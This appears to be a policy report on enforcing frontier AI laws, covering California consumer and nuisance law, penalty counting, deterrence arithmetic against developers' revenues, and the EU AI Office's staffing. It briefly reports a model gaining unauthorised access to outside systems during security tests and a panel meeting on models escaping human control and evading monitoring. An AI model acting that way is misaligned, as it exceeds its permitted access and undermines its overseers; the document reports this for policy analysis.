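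- A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. A violation of SB 53 could therefore also violate the Unfair Competition Law. In principle this could expose smaller frontier developers, which have duties under SB 53 but no penalties, though they would reply that the legislature meant to spare them.
- A practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it.
- A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, or the particular group at which it is aimed. The state does not have to prove that anyone was in fact deceived.

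The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, and the court must impose some penalty for each one. It can consider how serious, persistent and wilful the conduct was, and how much the defendant can afford to pay. The False Advertising Law carries a further penalty of up to $2,500, and since the two penalties are cumulative, one misleading statement can cost up to $5,000. District attorneys and some other public prosecutors can also bring these cases, so a developer could face a penalty even if the attorney general does not act. Courts can also order a company to stop the unlawful conduct, which is the main remedy under the Unfair Competition Law.

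A company may reply that another law permits what it did, a defence known as a safe harbour. Johnson & Johnson argued that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the instructions for its devices. The California Court of Appeal rejected this because the agency had not clearly approved the instructions as lawful, and a regulator's failure to prohibit something is not permission. A frontier developer would find it similarly hard to argue that SB 53 permits everything it does not forbid, especially as the law expressly preserves other remedies.

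Free speech may be a better defence. The court held that false or misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection, and it rejected the company's argument that the science was still debated, partly because the trial judge had found outright falsehoods in its materials. Statements about AI risk are often predictions, and experts disagree about them. An attorney general would find it harder to prove that a developer's statement "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" was false than to prove that a developer had lied about running a test.

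Every state has a general consumer law, so an attorney general can act without a frontier AI law. Florida has no frontier AI law, but its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times the amount in California's Unfair Competition Law. Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was not.

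New York recently strengthened its general consumer law. According to the National Law Review, the FAIR Business Practices Act lets the attorney general seek penalties and restitution well above the damages available under the state's older consumer statute. According to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, the act originally stated that it abolished a court-made rule limiting the attorney general to "consumer-oriented" conduct, but Hochul later signed an amendment removing that statement. The removal does not necessarily restore the rule, but it gives defendants an argument that the rule still applies. This could matter if an AI agent damaged a business that had never been the developer's customer.

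### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. The state doesn't have to show that the defendant deceived anyone or sold anything. If the state wins, the court can order abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the danger or pay for its removal. California and Florida both included nuisance claims in their suits against OpenAI.

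An abatement order is the closest thing the states have to the corrective measures in Article 93 of the AI Act. A judge could, for example, order a developer to contain its models better during testing. The order would bind the company directly, unlike a request from the Commission.

Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, and refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. A claim about a chatbot that customers chose to use might meet the same objection in some states. If a developer's own experimental agents attack other people's computers, the claim looks much more like a traditional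 nuisance claim, such as one against a factory that pollutes a river, because the developer still controls the source of the harm.

### How courts count violations

Whether a penalty of $2,500 per violation matters to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars depends on how many violations a court counts. Neither the Unfair Competition Law nor the False Advertising Law defines what counts as a violation.

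*People v. Johnson & Johnson* shows how large total penalties can become. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold mesh implants for women with incontinence or prolapsed pelvic organs. Its instructions and marketing left out or played down serious risks, including chronic pain. California sued in 2016, and after a nine-week trial without a jury, the judge counted every deceptive communication as a separate violation. The state had requested the maximum penalty, and he set it at half that, $1,250 per violation. The table combines this amount with the counts reported by the California Court of Appeal.

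| Communication | Unfair Competition Law violations | False Advertising Law violations | Penalty at $1,250 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions packed with the devices | 35,343 | 31,000 | $82.9 million |
| Printed marketing ordered by sales staff | 41,277 | 27,115 | $85.5 million |
| Printed marketing requested by telephone | 4,792 | 3,513 | $10.4 million |
| Visits to the product website | 29,011 | 21,839 | $63.6 million |
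| Training presentations for doctors | 61 | 50 | $0.1 million |
| Sales visits to doctors | 8,191 | 6,066 | $17.8 million |
| Sponsored meals | 8,199 | 6,029 | $17.8 million |
| Health fairs and other field marketing | 26,477 | 26,232 | $65.9 million |
| **Total** | **153,351** | **121,844** | **$344.0 million** |

The company lost its appeal on almost every point, but the court struck out nearly $42 million in penalties for conversations at sales visits, meals and health fairs, because the state had no evidence of what the salespeople had said. Penalties for the remaining 241,630 violations came to $302,037,500. The judgment became final in February 2023, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

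Courts have counted violations differently in other cases. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)*, a 1979 case about misleading newspaper advertisements, California argued for one violation per copy of the newspaper. The appeal court refused, since a single newspaper's circulation could have produced a penalty of more than $2.5 billion. It held that each publication was at least one violation, plus one for every person who read the advertisement or responded to it. Later courts have counted individual letters, or a percentage of a television audience. The judges in the Johnson & Johnson case accepted the higher count because the company had aimed its materials at doctors and likely patients.

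The website visits are the most relevant category for AI developers, who publish their safety claims online. Most of those claims address the general public, so a court would probably treat them more like newspaper advertisements and ask how many people read or acted on them. Even so, if 100,000 Californians subscribed to a chatbot after reading a false safety claim, the maximum penalty would be $250 million under the Unfair Competition Law, or $500 million if penalties under the False Advertising Law were added. An attorney general might also find it easier to prove what a chatbot told its users than what a salesperson said in person, if the company had kept the conversations.

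SB 53 also doesn't define "violation", but courts are unlikely to count website visits or readers when each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. They will more likely count missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, of which a developer might have a handful. The attorney general would need at least 303 violations at the maximum penalty to match the Johnson & Johnson judgment. In a case of widespread deception, a developer could easily owe more under the older consumer law than under SB 53, despite the older law's smaller penalty per violation.

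The constitutional ban on excessive fines limits how large a penalty can be. The court in the Johnson & Johnson case considered the company's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the company's ability to pay. The penalty was less than half of one percent of Johnson & Johnson's net worth of $70.4 billion. One similar statute, a federal law on medical devices, capped civil penalties at $1 million. The court acknowledged that this cap weighed towards finding the penalty excessive, but concluded that other factors outweighed it. A frontier developer facing a very large penalty under general consumer law would no doubt cite the $1 million limit in SB 53 to make the same argument.

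The case was also slow. Johnson & Johnson agreed in October 2012 to pause the deadline for a lawsuit while the state investigated, and the judgment became final more than ten years later. A frontier model might be obsolete long before a contested case like this ended.

### Paperwork and the power to test a model

One objection to relying on the states is that their frontier laws mainly punish missing or false paperwork. None of the three laws gives an attorney general a power comparable to the Commission's under Article 92 to obtain and test a model. A developer that publishes an honest framework, follows it and still releases a dangerous model has not violated SB 53.

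The objection is right about the frontier laws but underestimates what an ordinary lawsuit can uncover. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the FDA regulated the implants, and California won largely by comparing what the company knew with what it had published. The state called three medical experts, but some of the most damaging evidence came from inside the company. A senior medical executive testified that Ethicon had known of the risks when it launched the products. Another employee questioned in an email whether "transitory" was an adequate word for side effects that, in her experience, did not go away. Frontier developers also produce many internal test results and messages, which an attorney general could compare with their published safety reports.

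A lawsuit might give an attorney general access to the model. Section 2031.010 of California's Code of Civil Procedure allows one side to inspect, test or sample the other side's electronically stored information. An attorney general could argue that this includes a model or its weights. The developer would surely object that the request threatened its trade secrets and security, and the judge would have to decide whether to allow the inspection and on what terms.

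The Illinois audits will provide some outside evidence from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the report. The firm also writes that the attorney general receives the full report on request. Before the governor signed the bill, McDermott had written that the attorney general would automatically receive a copy within 30 days, but the attorney general may have to ask for it.

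Winning a case does not guarantee that the company must change its product or its warnings. The trial judge in the Johnson & Johnson case imposed $344 million in penalties but refused the injunction California wanted. The company had already corrected many of its statements and was revising others under an agreement with 42 states, and the judge thought doctors could find enough information elsewhere. He also worried that an order to change the labels could force the company to break federal law if the FDA had not cleared the new wording. A developer discussing a model with a federal agency could make a similar argument against a state's request to restrict that model.

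## The case that neither deters: what the penalties come to in money

A penalty deters a developer from breaking a rule only if the developer expects to lose more than it would gain by doing so. Several critics doubt that the penalties for frontier AI meet this test, though each has written mainly about either the EU or the US.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, complained in February 2026 of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". His group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released a coding model, which OpenAI denies. Johnston says the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, put OpenAI's possible exposure at millions of dollars. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit*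 (2026) concludes that SB 53 isn't enough. Christoph admires the EU AI Office's powers but notes that its 3 percent maximum is lower than the 4 percent in the GDPR and the 6 percent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during the bill's passage, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Brookings, a Washington research institute, says the law covers only about five to eight companies. If each of them paid the maximum for one violation, California would collect $8 million at most.

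### The deterrence model

Economists usually analyse penalties with a model by Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice that people make by weighing what they might gain against what they might lose. In the simplest version, a company can gain an amount G by breaking a rule, and it faces a penalty F with probability p. It will comply only if

p × F > G

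If the penalty is $10 million and the company has a 20 percent chance of paying it, the expected cost is $2 million. That is enough to deter a violation worth $1 million to the company but not one worth $3 million.

The company pays only if the regulator notices the violation, decides to pursue it, proves it and defends the result on appeal. If each of these four steps has a 70 percent chance of success, the probability p that the company pays is about 24 percent.

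This version assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 10 percent chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $10 million. A cautious board might comply at a lower expected penalty, while executives who expect to leave before any fine is imposed might need a higher one.

Investigators and prosecutors cost public money, while a higher fine costs the state almost nothing to impose. In the model, a government can therefore save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. The AI laws limit this approach by capping fines. Once a regulator is seeking the maximum fine, it can strengthen deterrence only by raising p.

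Later economists added that a penalty cannot exceed what the offender can pay, which matters greatly when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million. If the company could pay at most $100 billion, its expected loss is $10 million, so it would take precautions as though the danger were a tenth of its real size. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company could raise more by selling assets or new shares, but one that had just caused a disaster would find few buyers.

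One answer in the economic literature is to add prison sentences, but Article 101 and the penalty clauses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't provide for them. Another is to punish dangerous conduct before it hurts anyone. The frontier laws do this, since a developer can owe a penalty for skipping a test or hiding a result even if nothing goes wrong.

Ability to pay hardly limits penalties of this kind, because the statutes cap them far below what the companies could pay. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), an article on the company's draft prospectus. The highest EU fine on its 2025 turnover would be less than 1 percent of that.

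### The maximum penalties for four developers

The table below uses revenue for 2025, the latest full financial year, in US dollars. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) gives $403 billion, and Meta (2026) reported $200.966 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives $13.07 billion for OpenAI. Dina, citing Reuters, gives "nearly" $4.6 billion for Anthropic. The table uses $4.6 billion, so its amounts for Anthropic are slightly too high. For Alphabet and Meta, the EU column assumes that the whole group's turnover counts, which the Court of Justice has not yet settled.

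| Developer | 2025 revenue | EU maximum (3%) | One $1 million violation as a share of revenue | $1 million violations needed to equal the EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion | $12.1 billion | 0.0002% | about 12,090 |
| Meta | $201 billion | $6.03 billion | 0.0005% | about 6,030 |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion | $392 million | 0.008% | about 392 |
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $138 million | 0.02% | about 138 |

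Three percent of a year's revenue is 11 days of sales for a company of any size. The California penalty for one violation is $1 million, an amount that in 2025 Alphabet took in every 78 seconds, OpenAI every 40 minutes and Anthropic roughly every two hours.

New York's higher penalty for repeat violations narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At $3 million for every violation after the first, the state would need about 47 violations to match the EU maximum for Anthropic, 132 for OpenAI and more than 4,000 for Alphabet. Courts will probably count only a handful of violations under these laws, so none of these totals is realistic.

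The maximum EU fine is large enough for shareholders of the two largest companies to notice. It equals about 7 percent of Meta's operating income for 2025 and about a sixth of Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment. OpenAI and Anthropic made large losses in 2025, so spending is a better comparison for them. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its maximum fine equals about four days of that spending. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over a decade, Dina reports. That averages $142 million a day, which is more than its maximum fine based on 2025 turnover.

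Anthropic's growth also shows how quickly these figures go out of date. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.) A fine based on 2025 revenue would be at most 0.8 percent of that half-year's revenue. If the fine is based on 2026 revenue instead, the first half alone raises the maximum from $138 million to $489 million.

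The AI Act's alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million, so it does not affect any of the four. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30 percent of that, although the Commission would have to show that such a fine was proportionate.

The state frontier laws, by contrast, would not penalize a company as small as this start-up. Every developer liable under SB 53 has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

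### Releasing a model a month early

Suppose that OpenAI has a new model almost ready and could release it a month sooner by skipping a safety step that both the AI Act and its own framework require. The example is invented, and so are most of its assumptions:

- OpenAI's sales run at $40 billion a year, or $3.33 billion a month. They passed that rate in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).
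- The new model raises sales by 1, 5 or 20 percent. The highest figure has some basis, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that annualised revenue grew by more than 20 percent in July, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026). Attributing all of such a rise to one model is generous.
- OpenAI keeps half of the extra revenue after paying for the computing power that serves its customers.
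- The early release brings one extra month of these sales and no other advantage.
- The regulator imposes the maximum penalty, and the violation costs the company nothing else.

With a 5 percent rise in sales, for example, the gain is half of 5 percent of $3.33 billion, or $83 million. The maximum fine would deter if the probability of incurring it were higher than the gain divided by the fine. The table shows this threshold for two maximum fines, one based on OpenAI's 2025 turnover and the other on a turnover of $40 billion, which might apply if the Commission decided the case a year or two later.

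| Rise in sales | Gain from one month | Probability needed, EU maximum of $392 million | Probability needed, EU maximum of $1.2 billion | $1 million penalties needed if payment is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17 million | 4% | 1.4% | 17 |
| 5% | $83 million | 21% | 7% | 84 |
| 20% | $333 million | 85% | 28% | 334 |

The penalty for a single SB 53 violation is too small to deter in every row of the table. Even if OpenAI were certain to pay, $1 million would deter it only if the model raised sales by less than 0.06 percent. The $10 million maximum that California legislators dropped would have raised this threshold to 0.6 percent, still very little for a new frontier model. To deter OpenAI in the middle case, New York would have to prove 29 violations and obtain the maximum penalty for each. One skipped step might produce several violations, such as a breach of the framework and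 a false statement about it, but hardly dozens.

The EU maximum is a much stronger deterrent. In the middle case, a 7 percent chance of a $1.2 billion fine would be enough to deter OpenAI. That chance seems plausible, and a lower one might deter a cautious company. But the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence. If OpenAI expected a tenth of it, the required probability would rise to 69 percent. If that smaller fine were based on 2025 turnover, the required probability would exceed 100 percent, so even a certain fine would not deter the company.

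A little algebra shows why the two systems behave so differently. Let T be the company's annual turnover, r the proportion by which the model raises sales and m the share of the extra revenue that the company keeps. One month's gain is r × m × T ÷ 12, and the maximum EU fine is 0.03 × T. The fine deters if

p > (r × m) ÷ 0.36

If the same turnover applies to both the gain and the fine, it cancels out of the formula, and the EU maximum deters a large company as well as a small one. The state penalty stays at $1 million while the gain grows with turnover, so the penalty deters larger developers less.

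The EU maximum is most effective against companies that earn most of their money from something other than AI. If Alphabet stood to gain the same $83 million from an early release, a fine of 3 percent of group turnover would deter it even if the chance of being fined were only 0.7 percent. For OpenAI, on 2025 turnover, the chance would have to be 21 percent. Alphabet's figure is lower because its group turnover includes advertising revenue. Most of this extra deterrence would disappear if only the turnover of a small subsidiary counted.

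The weakest assumption may be that an early release brings only one extra month of sales. In a fast-growing market, a late model could delay all the growth that follows. Anthropic's annualised revenue was just over $9 billion by January 2026, and the company told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. If a month's delay in January had pushed all of this growth back by a month, Anthropic would have lost about $3.4 billion in sales by July. Half of that is 12 times its maximum EU fine on 2025 turnover. This is an extreme case, since customers who want a model may simply wait a few weeks for it, but no fine the AI Act allows would deter executives who expected such a loss.

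Attorneys general can get penalties closer to the EU figures under older consumer law. A penalty the size of the $302 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson would deter an $83 million gain if the chance of the penalty exceeded about 28 percent. But the attorney general would have to show unlawful, unfair or deceptive conduct on a large scale, and a court might find few violations to count if a developer released a model early without misleading anyone.

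On these figures, the sceptics are right that SB 53 and the RAISE Act, taken alone, do not deter. They are only partly right about the EU, where deterrence depends on how close to the maximum fine the Commission is willing to go.

### Costs other than the fine

All of this leaves out what a violation might cost a company besides the penalty. Defenders of the present laws can fairly reply that these other costs may be much larger, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

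Losing a market could easily cost more than a fine. A company that withdraws a product from the EU for three months loses more revenue than the maximum fine if the product's EU sales make up over 12 percent of the company's total sales. For a full year's withdrawal, the threshold is only 3 percent. Most of the evidence that developers fear this comes from a dispute that involved neither the AI Office nor the state attorneys general. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company said the move could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue. Even $1 billion would be seven times its maximum EU fine on 2025 turnover. But Anthropic was fighting the designation in court, which gave it a strong reason to stress the damage, and its revenue kept growing quickly. Two weeks after that report, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg,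 2026) identified the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a problem for the planned share sale. Developers and their investors evidently take the loss of a market seriously, but this evidence doesn't show whether they expect the EU to impose it.

A court order can also remove the gain directly by keeping the model off the market for the month in question. The case would have to move very fast, and the judge might still refuse. The trial judge in the Johnson & Johnson litigation refused an injunction even after finding widespread deception. The Commission's interim measures might work faster, if they survive a legal challenge.

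There is some evidence that companies change their products under pressure from the Commission. In its results for 2025, Meta told investors that it had agreed with the Commission on further changes to its "Less Personalized Ads" option in Europe. The prospect of further fines may well have helped produce that agreement. Meta also warned that legal and regulatory developments in the EU and the US could significantly affect its business, and that US trials over young users might result in "a material loss". None of this concerned frontier models. Christoph writes that platforms also began to take compliance with the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission opened its first proceedings, although none of these led to a fine in the first year. He does not measure the change.

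Legal costs are probably modest on this scale. Defending a case for ten years might cost, say, $100 million. That is a hundred times the penalty for one SB 53 violation, so a developer could worry more about the lawsuit than about the penalty. But it is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue, and settling would end the case sooner.

The best-documented of these pressures comes from securities law. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to its business, and investors can sue if the description is materially false. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic's warnings about AI previously helped to market the company but now expose it to legal liability. Anthropic's filing contained information that a regulator would want. Nolan reports that the company disclosed incidents in which its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during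 security tests. It also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

Applied to the first half of the year, that share comes to between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion, roughly six to eight times the maximum EU fine on 2025 turnover. The figure gives a sense of how much money can depend on how strictly a developer applies its own rules. However, Anthropic found these customers itself, and a customer's breach of its policies is not a breach of the AI Act by Anthropic.

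The filing is much weaker evidence that disclosure hurts a company. Investors could read about the incidents more than three weeks before trading began, yet the shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that value, a 1 percent fall would cost shareholders $20 billion, about 145 times the maximum fine. An enforcement case could plausibly cause such a fall, particularly if it threatened a major product. Investors might equally decide that the company could afford the penalty, and keep buying.

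A developer whose reputation suffers could lose customers and staff. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from just two customers, Dina reports, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave at will. If those two spent about the same, losing one would have cost Anthropic roughly four times its maximum EU fine. The company also warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. These are only warnings, and they don't show that customers or employees have left because a developer broke a safety rule. People can also react only to violations they know about, so a regulator that publishes a well-supported finding could do a developer considerable damage even with a small fine, while a confidential settlement for the same amount would do very little.

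## Staff and technical expertise at the AI Office

In Becker's model, a fine deters a company only if the company faces a real chance of having to pay it. At the AI Office, that chance depends on about 70 people in two units, who must notice a violation, understand it technically and prepare a decision that the Court of Justice will uphold. Roughly 40 of them work in the AI Safety unit, which deals with the most capable models.

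### Headcount in 2026

Published staff figures for 2026 range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they cover different parts of the Office. The highest comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after news about Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities. Virkkunen replied in June that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

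In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Days later, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reported a combined 71 people in the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. At the end of September, the New York Times reported that the safety unit had about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

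| Date | Part of the Office | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Whole Office | More than 140 | Agence Europe |
| June 2026 | AI Safety unit | Over 40 | Agence Europe |
| Late July 2026 | Evaluation unit | 36 | Stan |
| Start of August 2026 | AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance units | 71 | Politis |
| Late September 2026 | AI Safety unit | About 40 | Uuk |

The figures are consistent if Stan's evaluation unit is the AI Safety unit, as seems likely. That unit would then have around 36 to 40 people, and the compliance unit 30 to 35. The difference between the June and July figures is small enough that it could come from a few departures, or from different ways of counting vacancies and administrative staff.

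About half of the AI Office's 140 staff work on robotics, health, innovation and other subjects rather than enforcement. Probably fewer than 71 people supervise frontier models, since the Office must also enforce the rules for many chatbots and other AI products.

### Plans to grow

The Commission intends to hire about 40 more people for the two units in 2027, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It wants technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, so only some of the recruits will test models. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 to about 111 people. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*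 (2026) reported an expansion by 38 people as enforcement began. These are probably the same posts.

The Office has fallen behind such plans before. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but the following June Virkkunen put it at only "more than 140". In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to add 53 staff. An older opinion article in the European Business Review cites a December 2023 promise of 80 extra people to implement the AI Act, and objects that the Office seemed to be spreading them across all its activities.

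The Office's workload is also growing. The Digital Omnibus made it responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and MLex linked the 53 posts partly to this centralisation. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised for an administrative assistant whose main tasks may include helping to recruit staff for enforcement under Article 75, which covers those systems. Such recruits would add to the Office's headcount but not necessarily to its supervision of models. Christoph expected the new responsibilities to worsen the staff shortage.

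### Obstacles to hiring

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, blamed the shortage on pay, slow procedures and nationality restrictions. Recent AI Office vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said almost any other sector would consider these good salaries. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer more.

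Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The 2026 call suggests that the wait has not become much shorter. Candidates for the 40 posts had until 8 September 2026 to express interest. The Commission puts their names in a database, which it consults whenever a post becomes vacant. It may then invite the best matches to an interview, or to a multiple-choice test if they have not passed it. Since the Commission expects to fill the posts during 2027, some applicants could wait a year or more. A specialist with a permanent job might reasonably decline, because the first contract lasts one year and can be extended only to a maximum of six years in total.

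Applicants must also be EU citizens and know two of the EU's official languages. The citizenship rule excludes British, American and Canadian researchers unless they also hold an EU passport. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels.

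The Commission tries to balance nationalities among its staff. Nationality seems to have some formal weight in at least part of the Office's recruitment, because a vacancy notice, the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), refers to a list of underrepresented member states. Baneth, however, thought the balancing was an unwritten political preference, not a formal rule.

Despite these obstacles, the Office has attracted some well-qualified people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Early members of the safety unit included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the RAND research institute; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. But Transformer found that at least two members of the Office had left for the AI Security Institute in 2025.

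### The two vacant leadership posts

The Office began work in mid-2024 without two of its most important technical leaders, the head of AI safety and the lead scientific adviser. It had filled all its other senior positions, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). After more than 100 days without either appointment, *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, compared the Office unfavourably with its British and American counterparts. The British institute had taken under three months to hire people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier developers, and the American one had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, as its head of AI safety. In May 2025 the adviser's post was still empty, although dozens of people had applied,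 according to Euronews (2025).

The Commission has since filled both posts. Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, became head of the safety unit in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Commission announced Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). His appointment came about a year and a half after applications closed in December 2024, so the Office had no lead scientist while it wrote the Code of Practice and prepared for enforcement.

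### What it takes to examine a frontier model

In its 2026 call, the Commission is looking for ten kinds of technology specialist, which gives some idea of the range of skills an evaluation requires. Some would test models for dangerous capabilities or try to break their safeguards. Others would check how well a company protects its model weights, examine its computing infrastructure or run experiments on a model's social effects. The Commission also wants experts in particular dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

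If the safety unit divided its 40 or so staff equally among those four dangers, each group would have about ten people, some of them managers or administrators. Each group would have to cover every provider whose models carry systemic risk. The unit could probably examine one model thoroughly, but it would struggle to do the same for each new release from several companies.

Enforcement through documents needs fewer people, since a handful of lawyers can draft requests for information like those of August 2026. But someone then has to judge whether the answers are technically credible. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who previously worked at DeepMind, told Transformer that even designing sensible rules, such as computing thresholds, takes people who understand how companies train and deploy models. An evaluator who has never trained a large model may struggle to explain why a provider's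 method is wrong.

EU officials could narrow this gap in knowledge by working inside the companies. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier labs. The teams could see decisions as they were made, but the Office would have trouble staffing them. Sending three people to each of five developers would take 15 staff, more than a third of the safety unit. Officials who spent years alongside a developer's staff might also become too sympathetic to it, or take a job there.

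The Office can borrow some expertise from other parts of the EU. The cybersecurity agency ENISA, to which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. The Commission's Digital Services Act enforcement team is another possible source. Christoph points out that this team was larger and had experience from years of competition cases. It now has reason to study a frontier developer's product, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law. According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of interface recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

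### The Scientific Panel and outside evaluators

In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms and advise on which models carry systemic risk and how to evaluate them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. At the same time, the Commission appointed an Advisory Forum with a broader, less technical remit and members from industry, universities and civil society.

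The panel partly makes up for the hiring restrictions. Its members need not be EU citizens, though no country can have more than three. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 13 members from outside the EU. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI. The Office could not have hired either of them on its standard contracts.

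The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Alerts let outside scientists raise a danger that an overstretched staff has missed or would prefer not to address, though the Office still decides whether to act.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. The panel can evidently respond to events, but the Commission's page on it, last updated in November, lists no alerts.

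The panel cannot replace permanent staff. Most members work at universities and the rest mainly at research or public-interest organisations, so they presumably have limited time for the Office. The panel may also be slightly less independent than it looks. The Commission's list of members still included Abate in November, three months after he was appointed the Office's lead scientific adviser. If he remains a member, he could take part in issuing an alert to the Office he advises.

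Hiring outside evaluators, including members of the panel, could give the Office access to skills it needs only occasionally, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. But qualified evaluators are scarce, as Christoph warned, and developers and the British institute also want to hire them. The Office also needs its own experts to choose the contractors, set their tasks and check their results, because the Commission would have to defend those results in court.

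### Complaints and whistleblowers

With so few staff, the Office will probably rely on outside reports to decide what to investigate. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech website AI Founders, predicts that 36 officials will act selectively, mainly on complaints. The Office has three reporting channels, and each has limits that matter for frontier models.

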